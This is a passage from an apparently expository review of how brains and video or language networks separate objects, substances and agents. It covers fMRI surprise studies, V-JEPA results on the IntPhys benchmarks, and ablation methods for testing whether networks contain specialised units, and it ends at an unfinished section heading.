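In the first experiment, the researchers found no consistent response to surprise in their planned whole-brain analysis, so they explored particular regions. They preregistered the promising results as predictions and tested them in a second experiment with new participants and many more scenarios. The response to surprise faded quickly with repetition, so the main analyses used only the first scanning run of the first experiment and the first two runs of the second.

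| Region | First experiment (17 adults) | Second experiment (32 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Left supramarginal gyrus (objects) | Responded more to unexpected physical events only | Same result |
| Right supramarginal gyrus (objects) | Responded more to both kinds of unexpected event | Not significant (p = 0.062) |
| Left superior temporal sulcus (agents) | Not significant (p = 0.07) | Not significant (p = 0.52) |
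| Right superior temporal sulcus (agents) | Responded more to both kinds of unexpected event | Not significant (p = 0.14) |
| Right frontal cortex (multiple demand) | Responded more to both kinds of unexpected event | Same result (p = 0.003) |
| Anterior parietal cortex (multiple demand) | Responded more to both kinds of unexpected event | Same result, narrowly (p = 0.024) |
| Early visual areas | No difference | No difference |

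The left supramarginal gyrus provides the best evidence for a domain-specific response. In the second experiment, its response differed between expected and unexpected physical events (p = 0.023) but not between expected and unexpected actions (p = 0.28). The difference for physical events was about half as large as in the first experiment.

The result for the anterior parietal cortex is weaker. It only just met the study's threshold of 0.025, and a Bayesian comparison favoured a model with no effect of surprise by about five to one.

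Neither agent region showed a matching response specific to surprising actions in either experiment, so the present evidence on responses to violations shows only a single dissociation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the actions may have been too easy to explain, since people often change their minds or take indirect routes. Some earlier studies did find a response in the superior temporal sulcus to odder behaviour, such as opening a door with a knee when both hands are free.

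In both experiments, overall activation showed a crossover pattern, with the object regions responding more to physical events and the agent regions responding more to actions, whether or not the events were surprising. In the second experiment, these preferences remained in the right supramarginal gyrus and both agent regions after adjustment for motion, contrast and other visual features.

The second experiment also included events that involved both domains, such as an agent moving through a solid wall. In an exploratory analysis of all the runs, the object regions in both hemispheres and the right agent region responded more when these events were unexpected. This fits the evidence that infants represent people as solid bodies as well as agents.

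Liu and colleagues cite a related study of five- to seven-month-old infants that measured blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. Activity in the parietal cortex increased when objects moved discontinuously or changed speed. In a similar study of nine-month-olds, part of the left parietal cortex responded to a change in an agent's goal. Without localizers, however, it is hard to tell whether these responses came from object regions or from general attention. In adults, the supramarginal gyrus and the nearby attention region overlap so much across people that researchers can separate them only within an individual.

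### Comparing the two boundaries

In these studies, agents and objects produce their strongest responses in different lobes of the brain, while objects and substances produce theirs in neighbouring parts of the same areas. Hespos, Götz and Grootswagers point out in *A world of things and stuff* that the division between objects and substances differs from the better-known one between faces and places, which activate separate regions. Objects and substances may share much of their processing in the adult brain, and agents may share less of it.

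This comparison is tentative because the 2025 study included no agents and the 2024 study included no substances. The division between objects and agents is also incomplete. Two of the regions that responded more to objects than to substances resemble regions that earlier research found to respond about equally to dots moving like physical objects and dots moving like social agents. Paulun and colleagues suggest that these regions may respond to moving things regardless of what causes the motion.

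The finding of substance regions in adults is compatible with infants' failure to track hidden sand, because the adults were watching visible materials and did not have to remember a hidden portion.

### Activation and necessity

Neither study shows that people need any of these regions to understand objects, substances or agents. In the 2025 study, the regions distinguished objects from substances even though participants were only looking for colour changes, which did not require them to know how the materials would behave. A region can also become active because it receives information from another region that people do need for the task. Paulun and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the regions they found have a causal role in behaviour.

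Research on face recognition shows why testing whether a brain region is active is different from testing whether it is necessary. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage (prosopagnosia). If they can still recognise other objects, this suggests that recognising faces depends more on the damaged tissue than recognising other objects does. But some people with lifelong prosopagnosia show face-selective activity in the usual brain regions, so this activity is not enough for normal recognition.

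Brain damage may also help to separate the features that distinguish objects from substances. Cavina-Pratesi and colleagues, cited by Paulun and colleagues, used brain scans and cases of visual agnosia, a difficulty in recognising things by sight, to argue that the brain processes texture and form separately. This is relevant to substances, but the distinction between texture and form is different from the one between substances and objects, since a wooden cup is an object with both texture and form.

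Transcranial magnetic stimulation can test whether a brain area is necessary for a task in people without brain injuries. Researchers apply magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt a small area. They could disrupt the left supramarginal gyrus while people predict how a tower will fall or where an agent will go, then repeat both tasks while disrupting the superior temporal sulcus. If each disruption mainly impaired a different task, performance would show a double dissociation. The same people could take part in every condition, which is rarely possible with patients.

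The researchers would also need a difficult task involving neither objects nor agents, because pulses aimed at the supramarginal gyrus could disrupt the attention region beside it. Separating objects from substances would be even harder, because the regions that respond more strongly to each are so close together that pulses aimed at one might well affect the other, and an injury could easily damage both.

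## Testing networks with expected and impossible events

Researchers can run a violation-of-expectation experiment on any network that predicts video. The network processes the start of a video and predicts what comes next, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from the actual continuation. They compare this error between possible and impossible versions of the same event, as developmental psychologists compare infants' looking times. The error is usually called "surprise", but like looking time, it can be high for reasons unrelated to objects.

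### Prediction error as surprise

Most recent results concern V-JEPA, a family of video models developed at Meta. An encoder turns each small patch of a video into a list of activations, the patch's representation. During training, a program hides parts of the video, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the representations of those parts. The predictor does not have to reproduce the pixels, so the encoder can learn to drop unpredictable details.

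To measure surprise, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA the first frames of a short window and had it predict the representation of the remaining frames:

surprise at time t = Σ |predicted representation − actual representation|

The sum runs over all the numbers in the representation. The window slides along the film two frames at a time, and the average over all windows is the film's score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the impossible film has the higher score, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

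The "actual representation" comes from the model's own encoder. If the encoder discards colour, a ball that changes colour behind a screen will produce no surprise. Similarly, Baillargeon argues that infants miss changes in properties they did not include in their representation of the event. The surprise score also depends on which layer researchers use. According to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder gave more accurate scores than the final layers.

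### Four films from the same frames

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark that most later work uses or extends, usually called IntPhys. It tests whether a network expects objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. The films come in sets of four. In a simple set, each film begins with one or two objects, a screen rises and falls, and the film ends with one or two objects. The two films in which the number of objects stays the same are possible, and the two in which it changes are impossible.

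All four films use the same frames, which rules out a cheap way of succeeding. Suppose a model retains nothing about what went behind the screen. Its score for a film is then a part for the beginning, b, plus a part for the ending, e:

possible films: (b₁ + e₁) + (b₂ + e₂)
impossible films: (b₁ + e₂) + (b₂ + e₁)

The two totals are equal. The possible and impossible films contain the same endings, so a model gains no advantage if it simply predicts two objects less accurately than one. It can do better than chance only if its response to the ending depends on the beginning. This control works only when the screen hides the change. In half of the benchmark's 18 scenarios, the change happens in full view, and a model could detect it just from a sudden jump in the picture.

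### V-JEPA, property by property

Garrido and colleagues' best V-JEPA model reached 98 per cent pairwise accuracy on IntPhys without training on the benchmark. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, a set of simulated films, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. The researchers compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to identify the impossible film in words. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks.

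To compare properties, they trained five copies of a somewhat smaller V-JEPA and tested them against 20 untrained networks, because some films contain accidental cues that even an untrained network can pick up. The table gives average pairwise accuracy for the properties on which V-JEPA was reliably better than the untrained networks.

| Property | Films | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
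| | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Paths are continuous | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Shape stays the same | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inert objects keep their motion | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain for solidity, collisions or constant colour. This only partly matches the infant object system, since the model shows continuity but infants also apply solidity and contact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model's low frame rate may blur interactions between objects, or that such interactions are rare in its training videos. The solidity films in InfLevel-lab also depend on an earlier scene that the model cannot retain. The tests did not cover cohesion, the principle behind the sand result.

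The scores also depend on which films are compared. When a screen hid a break in an object's path, the best model ranked only 0.2 per cent of matched IntPhys pairs wrongly. When researchers compared any impossible film with any possible one, the impossible film had the lower average surprise 31 per cent of the time. Some scenes are harder to predict than others, and this variation hides much of the effect of the violation. People recruited online also made more errors without matched pairs, but their error rate rose less, from 40 to 47 per cent.

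Garrido and colleagues then trained a model on only 128 hours of unique video, which they describe as a week. It still exceeded 70 per cent on every IntPhys property, but the training program had replayed the footage until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years. Among models trained on different kinds of video, one trained only on short clips of people handling things performed almost at chance, while one trained on tutorials, such as cooking videos, did best.

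They conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. That conclusion is about how the ability arises, and whether the network has developed a dedicated object representation cannot be determined from pairwise accuracy.

### Harder films and children's video

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made a harder successor with 1,416 films. It keeps the sets of four and adds solidity to the properties tested. The scenes look realistic, objects stay hidden for longer, and in many films the camera turns away and back instead of a screen covering the object. People judged 96 per cent of the films in the main set correctly. The models of mid-2025 did far worse than on the original benchmark:

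| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representation | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representation | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed pictures | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |

These are each model's best results across various settings, so a score slightly above 50 per cent means little. Cosmos also complicates the earlier comparison, because it scored 85 per cent on the original films even though Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel-predicting models. They do so because it predicts in a format designed for generating pictures. Predicting in a learned representation may help, but it is evidently not the only way to do well on those films.

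Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory explains much of the drop. V-JEPA handles about three or four seconds of video at a time, and the new films last about ten. If so, the failure is like that of infants who lose track of soft objects behind a single screen, and we can learn little from it about the form in which the model represents objects.

Internet video is very different from what an infant sees, which might also explain the failure. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52 per cent in the same study, and Garrido and colleagues' 128-hour model scored 54. Su and colleagues argue that changing the amount and kind of video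 may not be enough, and that models may also need information about the viewer's own movements and actions.

The experiment is weak evidence for this because a test on which every model performs near chance cannot show whether one kind of training is better than another. The model trained on the children's video also received far less training. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, estimate from the released model that it processed about 260 hours of video, counting repeats, which is roughly a thousandth of what the 128-hour model processed. Su and colleagues note that the recordings are a small fraction of what children see.

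Every method once failed on IntPhys 2, but Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, reached 93.3 per cent with four networks that had learned only from still images. Each network turns a frame into a point in its activation space, so a film becomes a path through that space. They measured how irregular the path was, for example how sharply it turned and how much its step lengths varied. In each pair, they picked the film with the more irregular path as the impossible one, using whichever network gave the clearest answer.

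They do not claim that these networks represent physics. The networks process each frame separately, so they cannot keep track of a hidden object from one frame to the next, and the sets of four films were designed to make such a system fail. Some of the measures, such as the variation in step length, depend on the whole film, so the same ending may affect them differently depending on the beginning. The paired films may also differ in ways the designers missed. In either case, a model can score well on IntPhys 2 without keeping track of the hidden object.

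### Counting surprise only where the violation appears

A film's average score includes the walls, the floor and every moment before anything impossible happens, so Xu and Cai tested whether the extra error appears where the violation occurs. For each pair of films, they marked the first frame in which the relevant object differs between the possible and impossible versions. From that frame on, they marked the patches where the object's outlines in the two versions differ. They could then calculate surprise over the whole film, over full frames during the violation only, or over the marked patches only.

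They trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView, another set of recordings from children's head cameras. The table shows how an early version of this model did on the 150 pairs of test films in Physical Concepts, an older set.

| | Right on marked patches | Wrong on marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on whole picture** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong on whole picture** | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagree on 43 pairs, or 29 per cent. In 19 of these, the model is marked correct because its error was higher somewhere other than at the violation. In the other 24, the model responded correctly at the violation, but errors elsewhere in the picture masked that response. This version of the model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either score, so the rate of disagreement cannot be generalized to models that perform well.

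When Xu and Cai counted only the marked patches, the continuity score of the model trained by Su and colleagues fell from about 80 per cent to 54, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The score of the large V-JEPA model trained on internet video rose from about 68 per cent to 73. Counting only the marked patches therefore does not overturn the earlier claims about large V-JEPA models, but it removes much of the evidence that models can learn continuity from a small amount of children's video. Xu and Cai also describe how to mark the violations in IntPhys 2, but they report results only for Physical Concepts and the original IntPhys.

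Localized scores can also be biased, because background is easier to predict than a moving object. If an object vanishes, the marked patches show the moving object in the possible film and only background in the impossible one. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had more error at the marked patches in the possible film, which Xu and Cai suspect was due to the object's motion. Averaging over a full set of four films should reduce this bias, because the set also includes a film in which an object appears from nowhere.

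### Separating an impossible event from an awkward movement

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error depends on whether an event is physically possible or only on the movement on the screen. They made films of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so each movement was possible in one setting and impossible in the other. They repeated the comparison in 256 versions of the scene.

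| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| **Opening** | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Stopping produced more error over both the opening and the platform. If Hristov and colleagues had filmed only the opening, they would have found the impossible event more surprising and could have concluded that the model represents support. When they used a single cut-off for calling a film impossible, accuracy was 81 per cent over the opening and 27 per cent over the platform.

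The model may still have information about support, but prediction error is a poor measure of it. A larger effect of the movement could have hidden a small effect of the platform. In a separate test, a probe on the model's activations distinguished possible from impossible films in IntPhys 2 with 58 per cent accuracy.

Appearance also affects the error. For another V-JEPA 2 model, replacing a clip with one frame repeated throughout usually raised the error, even though a scene where nothing moves is physically simple. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested a smaller model that learns simple simulated worlds, using colour changes as a comparison. Objects either jumped to a random place or abruptly changed colour, and the jumps consistently raised surprise above its level in unaltered films. When Hristov and colleagues tested the same model, colour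 changes raised its error too. A sudden colour change is itself odd, so a response to one isn't necessarily a mistake, but high surprise alone doesn't show that an object principle was broken.

### Infant-derived tests for agents

IntPhys 2 tests only inanimate objects. The main attempts to copy the infant experiments on agents date from 2021. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* tests whether a model can discern the goals, preferences and actions of others, and AGENT uses 3D animations to test expectations about goals and efficient action.

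*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's five sets of tasks. They test whether a model expects agents to:

- take efficient routes, unless they have behaved otherwise
- keep seeking the object they sought before
- have preferences that differ from those of other agents
- go for a goal they can reach over one they cannot
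- take intermediate steps that serve a goal.

In each task, the model processes eight short scenes of an agent's behaviour, then judges how plausible a ninth scene is compared with a paired version. The 2022 model did this with an explicit statistical description of agents. Its success shows that such a description is enough for the tasks, but not whether a network trained on ordinary video would develop one.

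There seem to be no published scores from 2025 or 2026 for V-JEPA or similar video models on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The most similar recent work, *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), adapts classic experiments with infants and children for small language models trained on material such as speech to children. Text removes part of the problem that infants face, because a sentence about "the ball" already singles out one object and labels it. A language model could pass such a test without being able to divide a scene into objects or agents.

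The five sets also have no equivalent of the rod in the infant studies. A model that treats every moving shape as having a goal could pass all of them. To show that a model represents agents in particular, researchers would also need to show that the expectation disappears when an inanimate object makes the same movement.

### An interaction between event and material

The object benchmarks have the same gap. A high score on solid objects does not show whether the model would do equally well with sand, and an infant-like breakdown depends on that difference. The test therefore needs an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (possible or impossible) depends on another (object or substance):

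interaction = (impossible − possible, solid object) − (impossible − possible, sand)

Each term is a surprise score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solid object gives 0.62 for the impossible event and 0.50 for the possible one, while sand gives 0.71 and 0.70. The interaction is (0.62 − 0.50) − (0.71 − 0.70) = 0.11. Sand produces more surprise overall, probably because moving grains are hard to predict, but the subtraction removes this overall difference. The remaining 0.11 is how much more a missing object raises the score than a missing pile of sand does.

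The sand-coated object from the infant study would suit this test well, because the solid and sand films could end with identical frames. Eight films would be enough to cover one scene, with every combination of two materials, one or two items going behind the screens, and one or two piles at the end. The marked patches would also be the same for both materials, so researchers could use localized scoring without favouring either.

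Accuracy alone could be misleading. If surprise varies more from film to film with sand than with solids, pairwise accuracy will be lower for sand even when the average difference in surprise between expected and impossible events is the same. Researchers should report both the size of the difference and its spread. Since sand and solids start from different levels of surprise, they should also check that the interaction remains when they measure surprise as a proportion of its usual level. Finally, they should fix the context length in advance. Garrido and colleagues chose the best context for each property, which is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but choosing it separately for each material could create an interaction or erase one.

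A model that detected missing sand as reliably as missing objects could still have a dedicated object representation. It might have one part that tracks objects and another that tracks substances, as the neighbouring regions in the adult brain might. Or it might have a part for physical things that covers both sand and solids but plays no role in interpreting agents. Success with both materials would only show that the model's competence lacks the boundary between objects and substances seen in infants. A damage test would be needed to show whether the two abilities depend on the same units.

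If the model failed only with sand, the reason might be its training videos. Tutorials often show pouring but rarely show a pile of sand going behind a screen and reappearing. The choice of training footage alone reduced V-JEPA to near chance on solid objects, so it could easily do the same for a substance. Cohesion would become a much more likely explanation if the failure persisted after balanced training and the model also lost track of a solid object that broke into pieces.

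A similar design would work for agents, using a shape that detours around a barrier. Removing the barrier but keeping the same path should raise the network's surprise when the shape moves by itself and make little difference when something carries it.

No published study appears to have run the matched contrast between objects and substances on a trained network. The nearest results are the scores that Internò and colleagues list for video-generating models on LikePhys, a benchmark that includes solids, cloth and liquids. One model, ModelScope, scored 21 per cent on a pyramid of solid objects, 60 per cent on a river and 38 per cent on another liquid scene. The scenes also differ in their movements and in the physical laws they break, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the material.

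## Finding and disabling specialised parts of a network

A video network might detect when a hidden ball has vanished and also predict that an agent will take the shortest route. Disabling some of its units and testing both abilities again can show whether they depend on the same units.

Networks can develop specialised parts without anyone designing them. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, 2022). Networks trained on only one did poorly on the other, while those trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects. The same tendency appeared, to varying degrees, for other visual categories. This does not show that networks separate objects from agents, because recognising a face requires no understanding of goals, and an agent may have no face,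 as when an animated triangle chases a square.

The poor transfer between faces and objects suggests why the network separated them. If features that suit one task suit the other badly, a network that has to do both may do better with two sets. Objects and agents have more in common than objects and faces do, since people are also solid bodies that move. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that small networks specialised only when the features of their environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were scarce. They also found that building a network out of modules did not guarantee that the modules would specialise, so researchers can't tell what a part does from how the network is wired.

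### Choosing the units

A damage test starts with a contrast between two sets of stimuli. In November 2024, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the localizer from brain imaging to look for language units in language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. For each unit they calculated:

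t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average responses to sentences and to made-up words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of those responses, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. A unit has a high t if it responds more to sentences than to made-up words and the difference is large compared with the usual variation in its responses. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units with the highest t. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,311.

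Researchers could look for object and agent units by showing a network two sets of films of the same plain shapes. In one set, the shapes would move as if something had pushed them, and in the other they would chase each other. If the films showed balls and people instead, many of the selected units would just respond to faces or hands.

As in brain imaging, researchers should select the units with one set of films and test them with another. If they try several numbers of units and keep the one that gives the clearest separation, they need a third set, because picking the best result also favours chance differences.

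A unit can respond strongly to objects and still have no effect on the network's answers, because later layers may ignore it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, therefore selected units by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Each unit's score was:

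attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. A unit scores highly only if its activation differs between the two versions and the answer is sensitive to that activation. The score is an approximation, so Han and colleagues checked it by ablating the selected units.

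They also ran a stricter held-out test, selecting units with one task and testing the ablated model on different tasks. For example, they might select units with questions about what floats and test the model on questions about what bounces. Across six language models, ablating units selected with physical tasks lowered accuracy by 16.0 percentage points on other physical tasks and by 4.1 points on tasks about language, formal reasoning and social reasoning. Ablating units selected with social tasks lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on the remaining domains, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The 4.1 and 2.0 figures are averages over three domains, so they don't isolate the effect of physical units on social reasoning or of social units on physical reasoning.

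### What to put in place of the missing activity

An ablated unit still sends a number to the next layer. Suppose a unit's activation is about 6 when a ball is behind the screen and about 4 when nothing is there. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is far outside this unit's normal range, and an out-of-range value could lower performance by itself.

Replacing the activation with its average, 5, removes the information but keeps the unit at a typical level. This disrupts the network less, although holding a whole set of units at their averages may still produce a combination that never occurs naturally. The third option is to take the activation from another input. If researchers show a film with a hidden ball and give the unit its value from the matching film with an empty screen, the value is realistic but carries false information, so the ablation pushes the network towards a wrong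 answer.

Han and colleagues compared all three on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

| Replacement | Physical units: other physical tasks | Physical units: other domains | Social units: other social tasks | Social units: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from another input | 14.9 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
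| Zero | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the size of the difference depended on the replacement. Giving the physical units false information by substituting values from another input lowered performance about eight times as much as using their average value. With the average value, the model lost less than 2 points, so it could do most of the physical tasks without what those units normally contribute. A large drop after substituting another input shows that the units carry information the model uses, but it is much weaker evidence that the model needs them, which the definition of a dedicated representation requires.

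Researchers testing whether agent tasks need the object units should also report the result with averages. If the network processes film, they should say at what point in the film they disable the units. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation changed over time even in their simple networks, so units that matter while a ball is going behind a screen may not matter when it comes out.

### Scoring both tasks and comparing with other units

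After the ablation, researchers score the network on both tasks. Networks like V-JEPA need an extra precaution because their surprise score compares predicted representations with representations of the actual frames, and the same encoder contributes to both. If researchers disable object units throughout, the ball may disappear from both, removing the surprise. They can avoid this by using the intact encoder to represent the actual frames.

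The main control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen units, as in the study of grammatical agreement described earlier. In the 2024 language study, ablating 0.125 per cent of the units, chosen for their response to sentences, had a large effect on three language benchmarks (Cohen's d = 0.8), while ablating as many random units had a small effect (d = 0.1). The difference was also obvious in what the models wrote. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" with its top 1 per cent of language units ablated, but finished the sentence correctly with a random 1 per cent ablated.

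AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three random sets for each model. More sets would be better, because the spread across them shows how unusual the selected units are. The random units should also come from the same layers as the selected ones. If the object units are mostly in late layers and the random units are spread across all layers, a difference between them may be due to which layers they are in.

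A second control disables the least selective units, which respond almost equally to both sets of stimuli. If the contrast has found the right units, disabling the least selective ones should change the difference between the tasks less than disabling the selected ones. This control can expose a failed localizer. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* reports that disabling units selected for social or mathematical reasoning did no more damage than disabling random or least-activated ones. Least-activated units are a slightly different control, because a unit can be very active and still respond equally to everything.

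The three benchmarks in the language study all test language, so the result shows that language tasks need the selected units, but not whether other tasks need them too. The same method found units for reasoning or social inference in only some of the models.

Physical problems mention materials and social problems mention feelings, so units might group by vocabulary rather than by type of reasoning. A further control checks for this by using a network that cannot do the tasks. Han and colleagues also analysed which units the tasks share in GPT-2, an old model that performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. For video, the equivalent would be a network that can tell balls from people but fails the tests of hidden objects and goals.

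The number of ablated units also changes the result. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05 per cent of units lowered performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating the top 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The separation looks clean at the smaller size but only partial at the larger one, so researchers should report results for several sizes.

### A worked example

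All the numbers in this example are invented. A network receives pairs of films and has to pick the unexpected one, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The unexpected film shows a hidden ball vanishing in the object task and a shape taking a needless detour in the agent task. Researchers select the same number of object units and agent units, disable each set in turn, and do the same with random units.

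The two tasks start from different scores, so they divide each loss by how far the intact network was above chance:

proportional loss = (intact score − score after ablation) / (intact score − 0.50)

| | Object score | Agent score | Object loss | Agent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.85 | | |
| Object units disabled | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Agent units disabled | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
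| Random units disabled | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Disabling the object units lowers the object score from 0.90 to 0.60. The intact network scored 0.40 above chance on objects, so it loses 75% of that margin. The agent score falls by only 0.02 from a margin of 0.35, a loss of about 6%. Disabling the agent units shows the reverse pattern, with a large loss on agents and a small one on objects, so this is a double dissociation with a crossover.

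The smaller losses are unremarkable compared with those from disabling random units. Disabling the object units caused a smaller loss on the agent task (0.06) than disabling random units did (0.09). Disabling the agent units caused a slightly larger loss on the object task (0.08) than disabling random units did (0.05), but the scores behind these figures are 0.87 and 0.88. With 500 pairs of films, sampling error alone is about 0.015, so that difference is too small to interpret.

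Dividing by the above-chance score gives unreliable results when the network is barely above chance. A network that scores 0.55 is only 0.05 above chance, so a random drop of 0.02 would look like a loss of 40 per cent. Several video models scored in this range on IntPhys 2, which makes that benchmark poorly suited to damage tests on them. The proportion lost can also exceed 1 if researchers substitute activity from another input, because false information can push a network below chance.

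Now suppose that disabling the object units also damages the agent task:

| | Object score | Agent score | Object loss | Agent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object units disabled | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Agent units disabled | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The agent task now seems to need both sets of units, while the object task needs only the object units. We would expect this if the network represents an agent as a solid body with a goal. It would use the object units to follow the body and the agent units to interpret what the body does.

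Two other explanations would fit the results equally well. The object units might serve vision in general, which researchers could check with a third task that involves neither objects nor agents, such as noticing a change in the lighting. Or both tasks might draw on one shared resource, and losing it might harm the agent task more. There is no crossover to rule this out, because the network without object units does worse on both tasks than the network without agent units.

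Disabling the object units a few at a time could help to decide whether the two tasks share a single resource. If they do, disabling a few object units should give about the same scores as disabling the agent units, near 0.58 on the agent task and 0.87 on the object task. If it instead gave 0.75 on both tasks, the object score would be lower and the agent score higher than after disabling the agent units. A single shared resource of this kind could not produce that crossover.

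### Units with mixed functions

A network can also keep objects and agents separate in a way that no choice of units will reveal. Imagine a layer with two units, h₁ and h₂. The network has to carry two numbers through this layer, o for the position of an object and a for the goal of an agent, and training happens to mix them:

h₁ = 0.6o − 0.8a
h₂ = 0.8o + 0.6a

Suppose two units encode an object value o and an agent value a as h₁ = 0.6o − 0.8a and h₂ = 0.8o + 0.6a. Both values can be recovered exactly, since 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ = o and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ = a. However, disabling either unit damages both tasks, so a researcher who tested only single units would conclude that the network does not separate object and agent information. To disable the object information alone, the researcher can calculate both mixtures, set the first to zero and convert back to activations. The units then become −0.8a and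 0.6a, which preserves all the agent information.

In this example the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes separates them. Suppose they are not at right angles, with h₁ = o + 0.6a and h₂ = 0.8a. The object signal lies along the first unit, but removing that direction also removes part of the agent signal. The mixture h₁ − 0.75h₂ still gives exactly o, and 1.25h₂ gives exactly a. To separate the two signals, the researcher has to use a transformation that stretches and slants the space as well as rotating it.

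### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these possibilities into a method. They take the list of activations in a layer, h, and multiply it by a square table of numbers, Q:

z = Qh

The new list z has as many entries as h. It has three blocks: z_A for the first function, z_B for the second, and a remainder for everything else. The method has three levels, which differ in the kind of table allowed.

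- **Permutation:** Q only changes the order of the units, so each entry of z is still one unit. This level succeeds if the two functions use different units.
- **Orthogonal:** Q rotates the space and preserves all lengths and angles (QᵀQ = I). This level succeeds if the functions use directions at right angles to each other.
- **Invertible:** Q can be any linear transformation that can be reversed, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. The directions can then be at other angles.

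Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is invertible, so each level allows everything the previous one did. The limit on stretching matters because separating two nearly parallel directions requires magnifying small differences between them, including noise.

For networks that perform explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a linear readout could produce the right answer to task A from z_A and to task B from z_B. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step they calculated z, set one block to zero, reversed the transformation and let the network continue from the altered activations.

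They summarised the results in a double dissociation index, or DDI:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

S_A and S_B are the losses the ablations were meant to cause on tasks A and B. C_A and C_B are the unintended losses each ablation caused on the other task. The index takes the smaller intended loss, subtracts the larger unintended one, and counts any negative result as zero. In the first worked example it is 0.27 − 0.03, or 0.24. In the second, ablating the object units caused a loss of 0.29 on the agent task, so 0.27 − 0.29 is negative and the index is zero. The agent units were still highly selective in that example, so a DDI of zero does not mean that the network has no specialised units.

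The index uses raw losses in accuracy, so its highest possible value depends on the task. A network with perfect scores on two-choice tasks can lose only 0.50 before it is guessing, so index values from tasks with different chance levels are not comparable.

### Separation in recurrent networks

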